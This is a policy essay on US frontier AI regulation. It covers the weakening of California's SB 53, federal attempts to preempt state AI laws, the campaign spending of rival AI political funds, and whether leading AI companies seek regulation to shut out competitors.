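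Domestic law can only partly control the risks from models with published weights. It can require tests before a developer publishes the weights, which matters because nobody can recall them afterwards. For models from abroad, governments need either agreements with one another or defences that don't depend on the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Amodei reports an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

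The most influential argument against having strict laws at all is also based on foreign rivals. According to this argument, if American companies slow down, China will overtake them, and the world will get the same dangerous technology from a government that cares less about safety. Amodei accepts part of this, and wrote in January that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".

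Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the policy that follows from this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows companies down substantially, and getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If leads vanish that fast, a country gives up safety for an advantage it will soon lose. This is a good argument against sacrificing permanent rules for ordinary commercial leads. It is weaker if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, because a lead of a few months might then become permanent, as many who fear China expect.

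Whether the second assumption holds depends on the rule. Abiri argues that well-designed regulation often helps innovation, but he acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental rules. The expense and delay caused by AI safeguards are a better guide. A classifier that adds 1% to computing costs could hardly decide a race between nations, but a compulsory wait could matter more. Suppose a country leads by six months and releases four models a year, each building on the one before. If a rule delayed each release by two weeks, the delays could add up to eight weeks in a year, about a third of the lead.

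Abiri's third point is strongest for biological weapons. Being ahead of China would not protect Americans from a pandemic started with an American model. Removing safeguards to stay ahead would make such an attack easier, whoever won the race. Amodei thinks this is one of the few areas where rival governments might cooperate, because dictatorships don't want bioterrorism either. In other areas, he would use export controls on chips to slow China, so that democracies could use the time gained to be careful.

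Abiri describes what happens when every government expects the others to deregulate. Each lowers its standards to keep up, and all end up exposed to the same risks. The companies face the same prisoner's dilemma. There are signs of this among governments. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the American government pressed its allies to loosen their rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It left the duties on the most capable models unchanged, and its power to enforce them began on schedule. So far, Europe has been more willing to relax rules that affect many ordinary businesses than rules aimed at a few frontier developers.

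### Cut down before passing

A bill can lose most of its force before it becomes law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which went well beyond transparency, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Transformer, he questioned whether a threshold should be based on cost and computing rather than a system's actual risks. He then convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis for SB 53, which he signed a year after the veto. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so his doubts about thresholds can't fully explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

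SB 53 asked for much less, and it shrank further on the way. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes made to meet opponents' concerns:

| | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent audits** | From 2030 | None |
| **Revenue at which full duties begin** | $100 million | $500 million |
| **Maximum fine** | $10 million | $1 million |
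| **Risk assessments of models in internal use** | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Included contractors | Employees only |

The committee had approved the earlier version by 10 votes to 0. After the cuts, two business groups still opposed the bill and three others wanted further amendments, although the committee noted that some of these groups might not have had time to update their positions.

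CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that across the states, the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Illinois has since restored the audits that California dropped, so a weak first law doesn't always prevent stricter ones later. California's law gave Illinois a tested text to build on, and by then most large developers were already complying with the other requirements.

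Legislators can also weaken a law after it passes. Colorado adopted a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the federal Justice Department later sued to overturn it. Before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it in May 2026 with a law that mainly requires giving notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the change removed many important requirements for safety and testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

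### Overriding the states

Federal law could override all three state frontier laws at once, which is called preemption. The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried this repeatedly. This table draws on Broadband Breakfast and on Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

| Date | Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
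| Late 2025 | Preemption in the yearly defence bill | Failed |
| December 2025 | An executive order to sue states and withhold some broadband money | State laws remain in force |
| March 2026 | A White House blueprint for Congress | Not a statute |
| June 2026 | A draft bill to freeze state laws on AI development for three years | Not passed |
| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules | Proposed for comment |

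The March blueprint said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). The blueprint offered no federal safety rules for frontier models in exchange. The June draft did offer such rules, which shows that preemption does not have to weaken regulation.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the draft. According to LawAI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Trahan joined after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. The draft would have required licensed auditors to check large developers every six months. The maximum fine was $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

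SB 53 leaves open how to count violations. A daily fine would settle that, and it could be large enough to deter a company from dropping a cheap classifier. But the duties and the freeze on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

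The timing of such a bargain is also risky. Preemption takes effect the day the law starts, but audits need auditors, standards and ways to measure danger, which take years to build. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for a federal law on this ground. It finds that OpenAI specified preemption far more fully than the thresholds, measurements and assessors that the rest of the proposal depends on.

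Supporters of preemption reasonably complain about conflicting laws. Matt Schruers, who heads a computer and communications trade association, told Keith's panel that some states require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do it. He said such conflicts burden small businesses most. In Reason, a libertarian magazine, the policy analyst Matthew Mittelsteadt warned that 50 separate transparency laws could make AI models harder to understand, and supported one national law instead.

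The complaint is much weaker for frontier safety laws. Only three states have them, the laws are very similar, and they impose their full duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue. A developer that can train a frontier model has the resources to file an incident report within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, or to meet the 72-hour deadline everywhere.

One compromise is for federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Amodei now wants any federal safety law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". After the midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats both houses of Congress, Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act, her later bill with Obernolte, along these lines. The new version would override only weaker state laws and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November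 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

It won't always be obvious which law is weaker. The June draft would have required audits every six months and given companies 15 days to report incidents. Illinois requires an audit only once a year but gives companies 72 hours to report. If courts had to compare whole laws, a company could argue for years about which applied. Comparing them duty by duty would be clearer, and would hold companies to the stricter version of each duty.

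### Who pays for the opposition

Competition gives companies a reason both to drop safeguards and to fight laws that would stop them from doing so. For the developer that spends $10 billion a year on computing, a law requiring it to monitor AI agents on half of that computing would cost $1 billion a year. If a $50 million campaign lowered the chance of such a law by ten percentage points, it would save the company an expected $100 million in the first year. The same campaign against a law requiring a classifier that costs 1% of the computing budget would save only $10 million, so it would not be worth the money.

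Opposition is therefore likely to be strongest against the laws that would most change what companies do, which fits CSIS's finding that only modest bills have passed. Companies that have already dropped safeguards have the most to lose, and Amodei writes that the least responsible companies argue hardest against regulation. He also blames the amount of money at stake, which he puts at trillions of dollars a year.

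Leading the Future, a political fund that wants light federal rules, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action, a rival fund that supports stricter oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Competition therefore motivates donors on both sides, since a law would also make Anthropic's rivals bear costs that it already bears.

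The two funds fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. He lost the Democratic primary in June. But after OpenAI's staff protested, Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation he had planned to make to Leading the Future.

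In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These totals are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler also write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both funds largely withdrew from supporting candidates directly in the general election. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House with Public First's help. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Florida gubernatorial candidate Byron Donalds, who then endorsed state AI regulations that its donors oppose.

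Money spent on stopping a law has an advantage over money spent on passing one. A federal bill has to pass both houses and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats, and the president can veto it. An opponent needs to win at only one of these points. These obstacles make a stronger national law less likely, but they also protect the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed, because preempting those laws would require an act of Congress if the courts reject the executive branch's attempts.

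### Whether the largest companies want the rules

Critics of AI regulation often argue the opposite, that the leading companies are asking for rules because small competitors can't afford to comply. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, made this charge in September 2026 when he criticised the idea of an antitrust waiver, saying that companies asking for both regulation and a waiver wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Carney (2026) goes further in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, arguing that large companies have no need to capture rules that they created themselves.

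This is partly true. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic helped craft SB 53 and New York's law. Fixed costs also favour large companies. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion.

The usual reply is that the laws exempt small companies. Amodei writes that SB 53 and New York's law do not apply "at all" to companies with under $500 million in yearly revenue. That overstates SB 53's exemption, because a smaller company that trains a frontier model still has the law's lighter duties. A company that can pay for 10²⁶ operations of training can afford those duties. Most start-ups train nothing near that size and have no duties under SB 53.

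The large companies also haven't lined up behind the rules, as they would be expected to if the rules were designed to keep out competitors. Anthropic was the only frontier developer the committee named among SB 53's supporters, while technology trade associations opposed it or demanded changes. The amendments better fit a different kind of capture. Industry pressure removed audits and cut the fines, which made the law cheaper for everyone, including the largest companies, whereas rules designed to keep out competitors would have become more expensive.

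Ferguson's suspicion applies more strongly to the stricter system that Anthropic now proposes. Independent evaluations, regular risk reports and the threat of a blocked release would cost a company far more than publishing a framework does. A challenger would face these costs as soon as it reached the revenue threshold, just when it was becoming a serious competitor. In August, Ferguson said that the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling and that competition among developers was "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If that continues, more small companies will reach the frontier, and the fixed cost of compliance will matter more to them than it does now. A government could reduce the burden by paying for some of the evaluations or phasing the duties in as revenue grows.

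Exempting companies with low revenue answers the charge of regulatory capture but leaves a gap in safety. A company can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it earns much from customers. SB 53 requires a safety framework only if a company's revenue was high enough in the previous calendar year, so this company could release its most dangerous model with no legal duty to have one. The law counts affiliates' revenue, which stops a large group from avoiding the duty by placing a model in a small subsidiary, but an independent start-up has no affiliates. Anthropic's proposal would close most of this gap by also covering any company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that another law may be needed then.
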